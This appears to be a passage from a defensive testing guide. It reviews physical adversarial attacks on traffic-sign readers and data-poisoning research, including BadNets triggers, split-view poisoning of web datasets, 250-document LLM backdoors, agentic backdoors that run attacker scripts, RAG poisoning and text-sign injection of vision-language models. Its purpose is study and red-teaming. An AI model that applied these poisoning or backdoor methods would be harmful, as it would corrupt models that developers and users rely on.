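| LISA-CNN | Stickers that look like graffiti | 66.7% | Not given |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Black and white abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

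All these rates are for targeted attacks. LISA-CNN had to report a 45 mph speed limit, and GTSRB-CNN a limit of 80.

The most quoted result is that abstract stickers worked against LISA-CNN in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of frames from the moving car. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves, using standard designs, and had white-box access to them. They argued that an attacker could closely copy a carmaker's model by reverse engineering it, and that defenders should prepare for a strong opponent. That justifies running the test, but many people read too much into the result, which doesn't show that the same stickers would fool a product.

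The laboratory figure also comes from just 15 photographs, and some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the model scored "speed limit" at 0.37 and "stop" at 0.31, so a little more glare might have reversed the order.

The cropping matters more. A person cropped every image to the sign before classification, to match the pictures used to calculate the stickers. When Eykholt and colleagues instead cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The models were still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, but they gave the attacker's chosen answer less often.

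### The dispute over detectors

A car's software has to find the sign in an uncropped street scene before it can read it, and a model that does both is called a detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the sticker experiment. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

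Lu and colleagues gave several reasons to think that a classifier is a poor stand-in for a detector:

- Cropping closely and resizing to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to withstand.
- The classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64, so the attacker has more to overcome.
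- A detector draws its own box around the sign and rarely gets it exactly right, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box.
- The detector also sees the surroundings of the sign, which may help it.

They thought an attack on a sign classifier was of no particular interest in itself, because no application needs a classifier that works only on cropped signs. They claimed that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

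Their experiment was also weak because it used stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had calculated for other models. It therefore tested only a transfer attack, and the attack's failure proved little. A fair test required new stickers calculated against a detector.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked the YOLO v2 detector in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides the picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so any of 1,805 boxes might contain the stop sign. The new attack finds the box with the highest stop-sign probability and lowers that probability, then repeats until every box is below the detector's threshold, normally 25%. Because a detector has to cope with signs anywhere in the picture, they also varied the sign's size, position and perspective much more than in the earlier attack when calculating the new one.

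"Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors" reports that YOLOv2 failed to detect stop signs covered with adversarial posters in 85.6% of indoor video frames and 72.5% of outdoor ones. With adversarial stickers, the rates were 85% and 63.5%. Faster R-CNN, which had not been used to design the posters, missed the poster-covered signs in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones. The detectors missed the signs from up to 30 feet away, which is a short distance even for a slow car.

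*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) followed with attacks on the next YOLO version and on Faster R-CNN, again measuring success as the share of video frames in which the attack worked. It covered hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that isn't there.

These results answered Lu and colleagues' question by showing that physical objects can fool detectors. The 2018 attack also supports their warning that classifiers and detectors need different attacks, because it needed a new loss and a wider range of views. The supplier should therefore have its complete sign-reading pipeline tested. Giving the tester only the classifier and cropped images of signs would repeat the most criticised part of the 2017 experiment.

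### Tests on cars that people can buy

The best-known early test on production cars came from the security company McAfee in 2020. Its researchers used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in two Tesla models from 2016 read the sign as 85, and the speed control began to accelerate the car. Newer Teslas, which used a different camera system, did not misread the sign. The test was an unusually easy case, because a driver who glanced at the sign might also have read 85.

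One success on one old system is weak evidence about cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024. They don't identify the four, but list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

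They tested only hiding attacks, on two signs, the stop sign and the 25 mph limit. One car recognised both signs, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limits, which makes five pairings of car and sign. For each pairing they tried three published methods: the 2018 version of RP2, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues (FTE). They calculated each attack separately with each of two surrogate models, giving 30 combinations in total.

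The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure, where no other vehicles or people were present and the altered signs could not be seen from public roads. The researchers worked on sunny afternoons and checked the light with a meter. They started each run about 50 metres away, drove at 5 mph, and repeated each combination three times. All four cars recognised the clean signs in every run.

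| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign, but neither method worked on its speed limit reading. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate in the earlier papers, yet the RP2 stickers calculated on Faster R-CNN hid this car's stop sign in every run. Those calculated on the other surrogate, YOLO v5, never did. FTE, which had the highest transfer rate, failed in every combination. Published transfer rates were therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a given product.

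Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods because none of the code was public. On research models, their versions performed about as well as the originals or better, except for RP2, which did slightly worse. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. The failures can't be due to map data either, because no map would list a temporary sign on a roof.

Three runs are few, though, and an attack that worked 30% of the time would fail all three in about a third of such tests. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, including one they did not test, as if each brand used a single system. The researchers reported their results to the manufacturers concerned.

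### When a car remembers a sign

Attacks that had fooled research models did badly on cars, and Wang and colleagues found a reason in how the cars store the signs they have read. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. They then waited for up to a minute and drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place, which Wang and colleagues call "spatial memorization". Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

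A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose a car has ten separate moments at which it could detect a stop sign on its approach, and an attack fools it at each moment with probability 0.9, independently of the others. To hide the sign, the attack has to succeed all ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

One correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign, so the attack works on only about 35% of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once:

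1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999999999

This is practically certain. Even an appearing attack that fooled the car at only one moment in ten would work on 65% of approaches. A hiding attack would need to succeed about 99% of the time at each moment to work on 90% of approaches.

Real frames are not independent. A sticker that works from 20 metres will probably also work from 19, because the two images are nearly the same. If the hiding attack always succeeded or failed at all ten moments together, it would work on 90% of approaches, the same rate as at any single moment. The true figure for a given car is probably between 35% and 90%, and the tester can find it only by driving up to the sign many times.

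Wang and colleagues built two measures on the same idea, so that researchers without a fleet of cars can estimate the effect. They divide the distance *d* at which the model normally detects the sign into *n* stretches and measure the share of frames fooled in each, *fᵢ*. The car travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to memorise a sign. For hiding and appearing attacks respectively, the estimated success rates are

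SysHA = Πᵢ (*fᵢ*)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − *fᵢ*)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

For the same share of frames fooled, SysAA is never lower than SysHA. If half of all frames are fooled and the system has five opportunities to memorise the sign, SysHA is about 3% and SysAA is about 97%.

RP2 shows how much the choice of measure can change a result. With white-box access, printed RP2 stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%. At 30 mph, with a car that needs a full second to memorise a sign, SysHA comes to about 15%. If the car needs only half a second, it is about 2%. Averaged over a range of speeds and memory times, Wang and colleagues obtained these figures:

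| Method | White-box: frames fooled | White-box: SysHA | Transfer: frames fooled | Transfer: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The ranking of attacks can also change with the measure used. Measured by share of frames, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the appearing attack did better, with 87.6% success against 45.1% for the hiding attack.

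These measures multiply the results for different stretches as if they were independent, so they have the same weakness as the ten-moment model and may make hiding attacks look harder than they are. The cars on the roof also moved slowly, which gave them far more time to detect each sign than they would have on a road. A car takes over 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. The extra time may have made some attacks fail that would work at normal speed.

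Memory also can't fully explain the failed attacks. One of the four cars no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested, so it showed no evidence of this kind of memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. The two successful attacks were on a car that does have a memory. Wang and colleagues present memorisation as one potential major factor, and differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models are likely to be another.

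The supplier fears that the software will report a speed limit sign where there is a stop sign. Wang and colleagues did not test such misreadings, but they discuss how the car's memory of earlier readings would affect them. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, when the sign first comes into range. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work close to the sign, or the display may switch between the two signs or show both. The tester needs to know which rule the car follows before she can decide at what distance the stickers have to work.

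This also affects how she should read the 84.8% from the moving-car test. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and with 84.8% of frames wrong, the vote would produce the wrong sign. In a car that stores the first stop sign it detects, the remaining 15.2% of frames might be enough to defeat the attack.

### Smaller stickers and signs with words on them

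Recent work has moved towards stickers that people are less likely to notice and towards vehicles that can read text.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the altered pattern in a thin band around the edge of the sign and left the number or symbol in the middle clear. They printed the results on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and cropped the photographs. The attack fooled the model they had used to calculate it 78.3% of the time, and three other models between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time. The success rate fell as the distance increased.

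The distances need to be scaled up before these rates are applied to a road. An American stop sign is about 76 centimetres wide, and a sheet of A4 is 21 centimetres wide. If the printed sign filled the width of the page, the furthest photograph corresponds to a real stop sign about 5.4 metres away, which a car at 30 mph would reach in 0.4 seconds. The models were also classifiers, so the test has the same limits as the original sticker experiment, as well as using a smaller print. Ji and colleagues measured how well the band blended in by comparing images numerically, and they leave studies with human observers for later. The result is a good reason for the supplier to include the edge of the sign in its own tests, but it doesn't show that a car would miss the sign.

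Some experimental vehicles and drones act on the output of a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and answers in words, such as "stop" or "turn right". The model may treat an instruction on a poster as a command. A conventional sign reader can't follow such an instruction because it can choose only from a fixed list of signs.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied such attacks using signs that anyone can read. In one example, a person held up a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing. The driving system ignored the sign and stopped, but it drove on when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. Their method therefore searches for wording and appearance together, including colour, font, size and position. It looks for a sign that works across many images of a scene, because the attacker doesn't know exactly which image the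 vehicle will capture.

The attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases against a driving system, 72.8% of simulated drone landings, 95.5% of cases against a drone system that tracks objects, and at least 87% of cases on a real robotic vehicle. It worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, but Burbano and colleagues assume that he can query the model beforehand and knows its standing instructions, which might not be true of a vandal. Like the early sticker results, these rates can't be applied to cars on sale, because the tests used research systems.

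Telling the model to ignore all text would be a poor defence, because real road signs carry text too. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows an undefended model making two opposite mistakes in edited street scenes. In one, it followed an instruction on a billboard and turned right, although the driver's instruction was to go straight ahead. In the other, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The paper's proposed defence checks whether the text is relevant and fits the rest of the scene, and it handled both cases correctly. These are single examples, so they don't give a success rate.

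A supplier whose product only classifies signs can leave text attacks out of its test plan and record the reason. A carmaker that passes the same camera images to a vision-language model needs a separate test with readable signs. That test should include genuine signs that the vehicle must obey, because otherwise a system that ignores every sign would pass.

### From the bench to the whole vehicle

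The experiments suggest an order for the stages of the supplier's own physical test. Each stage costs more than the one before and adds something the previous one left out.

| Stage | What the tester uses | What she counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | Printed signs, the production camera and the full sign-reading software | Wrong readings at each distance and angle |
| Closed track | Full-size signs and a moving camera | Wrong readings in each stretch of the approach |
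| Whole vehicle | A complete car, with the carmaker's agreement | Approaches on which the car shows or does the wrong thing |

On the bench, the tester can change one condition at a time. She should photograph a clean sign in every position, and also a sign with stickers of the same size and colours in a random pattern. If the random stickers cause as many errors as the calculated ones, the software has trouble with dirty or damaged signs in general, which is a different fault for the supplier to repair. She should first calculate the attack using the model file, since stickers that fail with that advantage are unlikely to succeed without it. The results for each position matter more than the average, because an attack meant to hide the sign can fail if the software detects it along just one stretch of the approach.

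The closed track adds movement, changing light and a sign of the right size. As far as the site allows, the tester should start beyond the point where the software first reads the clean sign and drive at normal speeds for a road with that sign. Time is the main difficulty. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, and they estimated that 30 runs of each would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely. The tester can reduce this problem by testing fewer signs more times each and by alternating clean and altered signs, so that both are tested in similar light.

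When testing the whole vehicle, she first checks how the car behaves with clean signs. She can repeat the experiment in which the sign disappears before the car moves, to find out whether the car remembers the sign and whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. Then she runs the attack and counts each approach to the sign, rather than each frame, as one trial. Thousands of frames from three approaches are still only three trials, so she has to base her confidence interval on three.

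The tester should also record more than the dashboard display. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so their results don't show whether any car would have braked. The supplier is worried about braking. To test that, she needs a car that acts on the sign, an empty site and a safety driver who can take over.

An attack may fool the camera software on the track and then fail in the car because of the car's memory or map. The supplier should keep both results in the report, because the weakness is still in its software and another carmaker may install that software in a car that has neither protection.

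## Testing whether training data can be poisoned

The physical test used stickers to try to fool a model trained on untampered data. In the next test, the tester takes the role of the dataset contributor from the threat model, who slips photographs into a public dataset and waits for the supplier to train on it. She has to find out whether such photographs would reach the training set and how many would be needed to change the model's behaviour.

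### What a corrupted example teaches

Training looks for the weights θ with the lowest total loss:

θ\* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ *L*(*f*(θ, *xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Each photograph *xᵢ*, with its label *yᵢ*, adds one term to the sum, regardless of who supplied it. An attacker who supplies photographs can therefore damage the model generally, cause a single targeted error, or plant a backdoor.

An attacker who wants to make the model less accurate overall might attach random labels to sign photographs. This takes many photographs, because the wrong labels contradict each other as well as the correct ones, and the weights that fit the correctly labelled majority still give the lowest total error. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that neural networks withstand large amounts of random label noise, but a minuscule amount of deliberately chosen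 noise can produce a particular mistake.

With language models, researchers can measure general damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words the model treats as equally likely. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the relative increase on clean text when a share ε of the training data is corrupt:

(*P*poisoned(ε) − *P*clean) / *P*clean

If perplexity rises from 20 to 21, the damage is 5%. The paper finds that the damage grows as a power of ε, and that the exponent depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. A share of poisoned data that does little harm to one model may therefore do more to another. But this kind of poisoning lowers the model's scores on ordinary tests, so the developer has a fair chance of noticing it.

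An attacker can cause a targeted error even with photographs whose labels are correct, which is known as clean-label poisoning. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from an honest photograph *b*, say of a speed limit sign, and a photograph *t* of the stop sign that they want the model to misread. They then look for an image *p* that solves

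*p* = argmin over *x* of ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here φ(*x*) stands for the features of an image *x*, the numbers a network computes just before it chooses a class. The first part of the formula pulls the features of *p* towards those of the stop sign *t*. The second, weighted by β, keeps *p* looking like the original speed limit sign, so a person checking the labels sees nothing wrong. To fit *p*, the network has to assign the region of feature space around it to "speed limit", so it tends to classify *t* as a speed limit sign too.

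One such image was enough when the developer retrained only the last part of a ready-made network, a form of transfer learning. Retraining the whole network also changes φ, and the attack then needed about 50 images, each with a faint overlay of the target. *MetaPoison* (2020) instead chose poisons by approximating how training would respond to them, and succeeded against networks trained from scratch. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) made poisons that worked on networks the attacker had not seen. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these attacks, because only the target changes class.

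A backdoor suits an attack on road signs better than poisoning that causes an error on one specific image, because a moving car never takes exactly the same photograph twice. A backdoor is also easy for a model to learn. If every training photograph with a yellow square on the sign has the label "speed limit", the square predicts the label perfectly. The model can lower its loss by learning this extra rule while classifying signs without the square as before.

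### BadNets: a yellow square on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) taught a detector to classify marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They used 8,612 photographs of American signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning. They added copies of stop-sign photographs with a mark the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and labelled the copies "speed limit". They trained a separate model for each of three marks.

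| Mark | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the yellow square, average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the model would probably have passed an acceptance test based on the average. But accuracy on speed limit signs fell by more than five points. A buyer who checked each class might have become suspicious, although a poor training run could also cause such a drop.

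The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, but this result comes from a single photograph. They also tested whether the square alone would confuse an unpoisoned model, by comparing it with a network trained to give any wrong label to signs marked with the square. The unpoisoned model still classified 82.0% of marked signs correctly, compared with 1.3% for the poisoned one.

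Part of the poisoning's effect survived further training. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a poisoned network on clean Swedish signs, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs bearing the trigger. A network that had not been poisoned scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining.

In BadNets, Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process and can change its settings. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the attack still worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set. An outsider would struggle to supply that much of a large dataset. BadNets therefore shows that a model with a backdoor can keep nearly normal accuracy, but it does not show that someone who only contributes data could plant one.

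### How an outsider gets data in

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's picture instead of the one the compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

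"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 of the about 408 million images it lists. To see whether anyone still downloaded the images on such lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

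The researchers tested the effect on their own computers. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. The attacker could change only the images, not their captions.

Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders use periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. The snapshot program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time the edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expect rate limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

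ATLAS also records two incidents outside the laboratory. One involved Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, which Microsoft released in March 2016. Users sent it many abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay could also repeat a user's words on request, so an offensive post doesn't by itself show that it had learned from the abuse.

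The other incident involved VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to share suspicious files. In 2020 researchers at McAfee noticed a surge in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files and demands payment. Somebody had used a program to make many altered copies of one sample and uploaded them. Several companies' products classified the copies as that ransomware, although most of the copies would not run. In both incidents the attackers used a channel open to the public, and neither record includes a measured attack success rate.

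Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. By 2026, opponents of AI were running tools meant to spoil training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three such tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. One page had also reached FineWeb, a cleaned dataset made from that archive. This shows that deliberately bad text can get through cleaning, but one page in a dataset of that size is not evidence that any model was harmed.

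### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers long described poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controls. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, assumed a share of 0.1%. If an attack's success depends on this share, large models are safer, because developers train them on more data and the attacker has to produce more poison to reach the same share.

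Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random points in the training data. They did every run three times, which made 72 models.

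Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

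The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size. The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
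| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The poisoned share of the training data is almost 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack works equally well. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the smaller share. A larger training set also gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

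Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

However, the figure of 250 comes from one attack, which made the model produce gibberish. That is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may take more examples. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters.

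### What happens after filtering and further training

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many malicious comments on ordinary web pages would get through the filters. They posted nothing on real sites. They took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

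0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. This is a lot for a person but feasible for an automated program if websites don't block it. The estimate applies to one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Online advertisements, tested by the same method, were ruled out as a route because their content never reached the extracted text.

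Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which removes some kinds of poison better than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose survived.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that carry out commands on a user's computer, and poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data with documents teaching that a certain trigger calls for downloading and running a script from the attacker's website. All later training was clean. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

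| Model size | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes an attack look stronger than it is on a single attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time would score 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27%. Hu and colleagues justify the choice by pointing out that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times.

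The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and clean models never issued the command. But 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents here. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant this one.

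In other experiments, later training did counteract the poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean training on people's preferences between answers then deactivated the backdoor. The effect of Graf and colleagues' false product claims also faded. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons after initial training, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

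The results may disagree because of what the clean data covers. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, and it left their backdoor almost unchanged. That collection contains many examples of how to answer harmful requests, which directly oppose a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but few of which commands to run on a computer. A developer shouldn't count on later training to remove a backdoor unless that training covers the behaviour the backdoor triggers.

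These results concern language models, and the supplier of a sign reader can't take its own threshold from them. It has to measure one.

### Tracing harmless records through the pipeline

The tester starts by listing every source of training data and everyone who can add to it or change it. For the supplier, the list might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | How the tester imitates them |
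|---|---|---|
| Public sign dataset, as a list of web addresses | Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list | Changes the picture behind an address on a private test server |
| Photographs from drivers | Anyone with an account | Uploads through a test account |
| Labels from a contractor | The contractor's staff | Changes labels in a copy of one delivery |
| Photographs from the supplier's test cars | Employees with access to the storage | Adds files with an ordinary employee's permissions |

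She runs all of this on a private copy of the pipeline, with the same software and checks as the real one. Then she inserts marked records, which are harmless photographs she can recognise later, such as one of a sign with an invented route number. She can't rely on the file's digital fingerprint alone, because the pipeline may resize the picture and so change the fingerprint.

The tester's first batch of samples should have correct labels, to test whether an outsider can get any data into the training set. Later batches can have wrong labels, to test whether the supplier's checks catch them. The tester should also include some clean-label poisons, because their labels are correct and a label check can't catch them.

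Graf and colleagues' calculation is a good model for recording the results, because it shows where the records dropped out. Suppose the tester inserts 200 photographs. The download keeps 180, the removal of duplicates leaves 90, and 80 pass the label check. The inclusion rate is 40%, and most of the protection comes from removing duplicates, which wasn't designed for security. An attacker who sent varied photographs might avoid that step.

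If none of the 200 test photographs gets into the training data, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who submitted 20,000 photographs might get 300 of them accepted. The report should give this upper limit instead of calling the source safe.

### Training a small copy with rising amounts of poison

Next, the tester must find out how many poisoned photographs the attack needs. She trains small models on a separate computer, using a yellow square as the trigger and labelling stop signs that carry it "speed limit". In the example below, she trains five models at each of four poison counts and five on clean data for comparison, making 25 in total. The results are invented.

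| Poisoned photographs | Accuracy on clean signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits: average | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 0–1% |
| 30 | 96.1% | 1% | 0–3% |
| 100 | 95.9% | 14% | 2–41% |
| 300 | 95.8% | 88% | 79–95% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 97% | 96–99% |

She should plot both percentages against the poison count. Here the backdoor starts working between 100 and 300 photographs, while clean accuracy barely changes and so doesn't reveal it. With an inclusion rate of 40%, an attacker who needs 300 photographs in the training set has to submit 750. The supplier can compare that number with how many the contributor in its threat model could submit.

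The tester needs the row with no poison because the square alone may confuse a model trained on clean data, as it did slightly in the BadNets experiment. She also needs photographs with a similar mark, such as a blue square. If they trigger the same error, the model has learned a broader rule than she intended. Souly and colleagues made a similar check using strings that resembled their trigger. All the test photographs should show road signs that were not in the training data.

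Tests on a small copy of the model can give misleading results. The copy has a smaller training set, so the tester has to decide whether to match the number of poisoned examples in a real attack or their share of the data. The 250-document study supports matching the number, but it tested only language models. The safest course is to train copies of two or three sizes and see whether the number or the share predicts the results. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable, so tests on a small copy may also underestimate the danger to the full product.

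The tester never trains or alters the production model. She would learn little more from poisoning it than from poisoning the copies, and the supplier would then have to retrain it from clean data. The isolated computer should have no write access to the real data store, and she should delete the poisoned models after the test. Before its next real training run, the supplier should search the production data for her invented route numbers. If one turns up, the isolation failed and poisoned photographs may also have reached the production data.

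### Poison that works without training

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents for passages that match a user's question and gives them to a language model, which bases its answer on them. Anyone who can write to the store can influence the answers immediately, without retraining the model.

An attack has to succeed twice. The search must pick the poisoned document, and the document must then change the answer:

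P(wrong answer) = P(retrieved) × P(wrong answer, given that it was retrieved)

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question. A large document store may offer little protection, because the poisoned documents only have to outrank the few legitimate ones on the same subject. The figure applies only to questions chosen in advance, so it doesn't mean that five documents could corrupt every answer.

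The sign reader has no such store, but a carmaker's repair assistant might search a collection of manuals and mechanics' notes. To test the assistant, a red-teamer copies the collection and adds a note to the copy about an invented part with an invented serial number. She then asks 50 differently worded questions about the part and records how often the search finds the note and how often the number appears in the answer. If the search finds the note 40 times (80%) and the assistant repeats the number in 30 of those cases (75%), the overall success rate is 60%. She should also test a note that contradicts a genuine manual, because the assistant may be easier to mislead about an invented part, for which it has no competing information.

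This kind of poison is easier to remove. Once the carmaker deletes the note, the tester asks the same 50 questions again. If the serial number still appears, the system has kept a copy somewhere, perhaps in a store of recent answers.

### Fixes and the retests that go with them

A content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, protects against swapped images because even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The people who compile a dataset publish a hash for each image, and the download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported their findings, six of the datasets added hashes.

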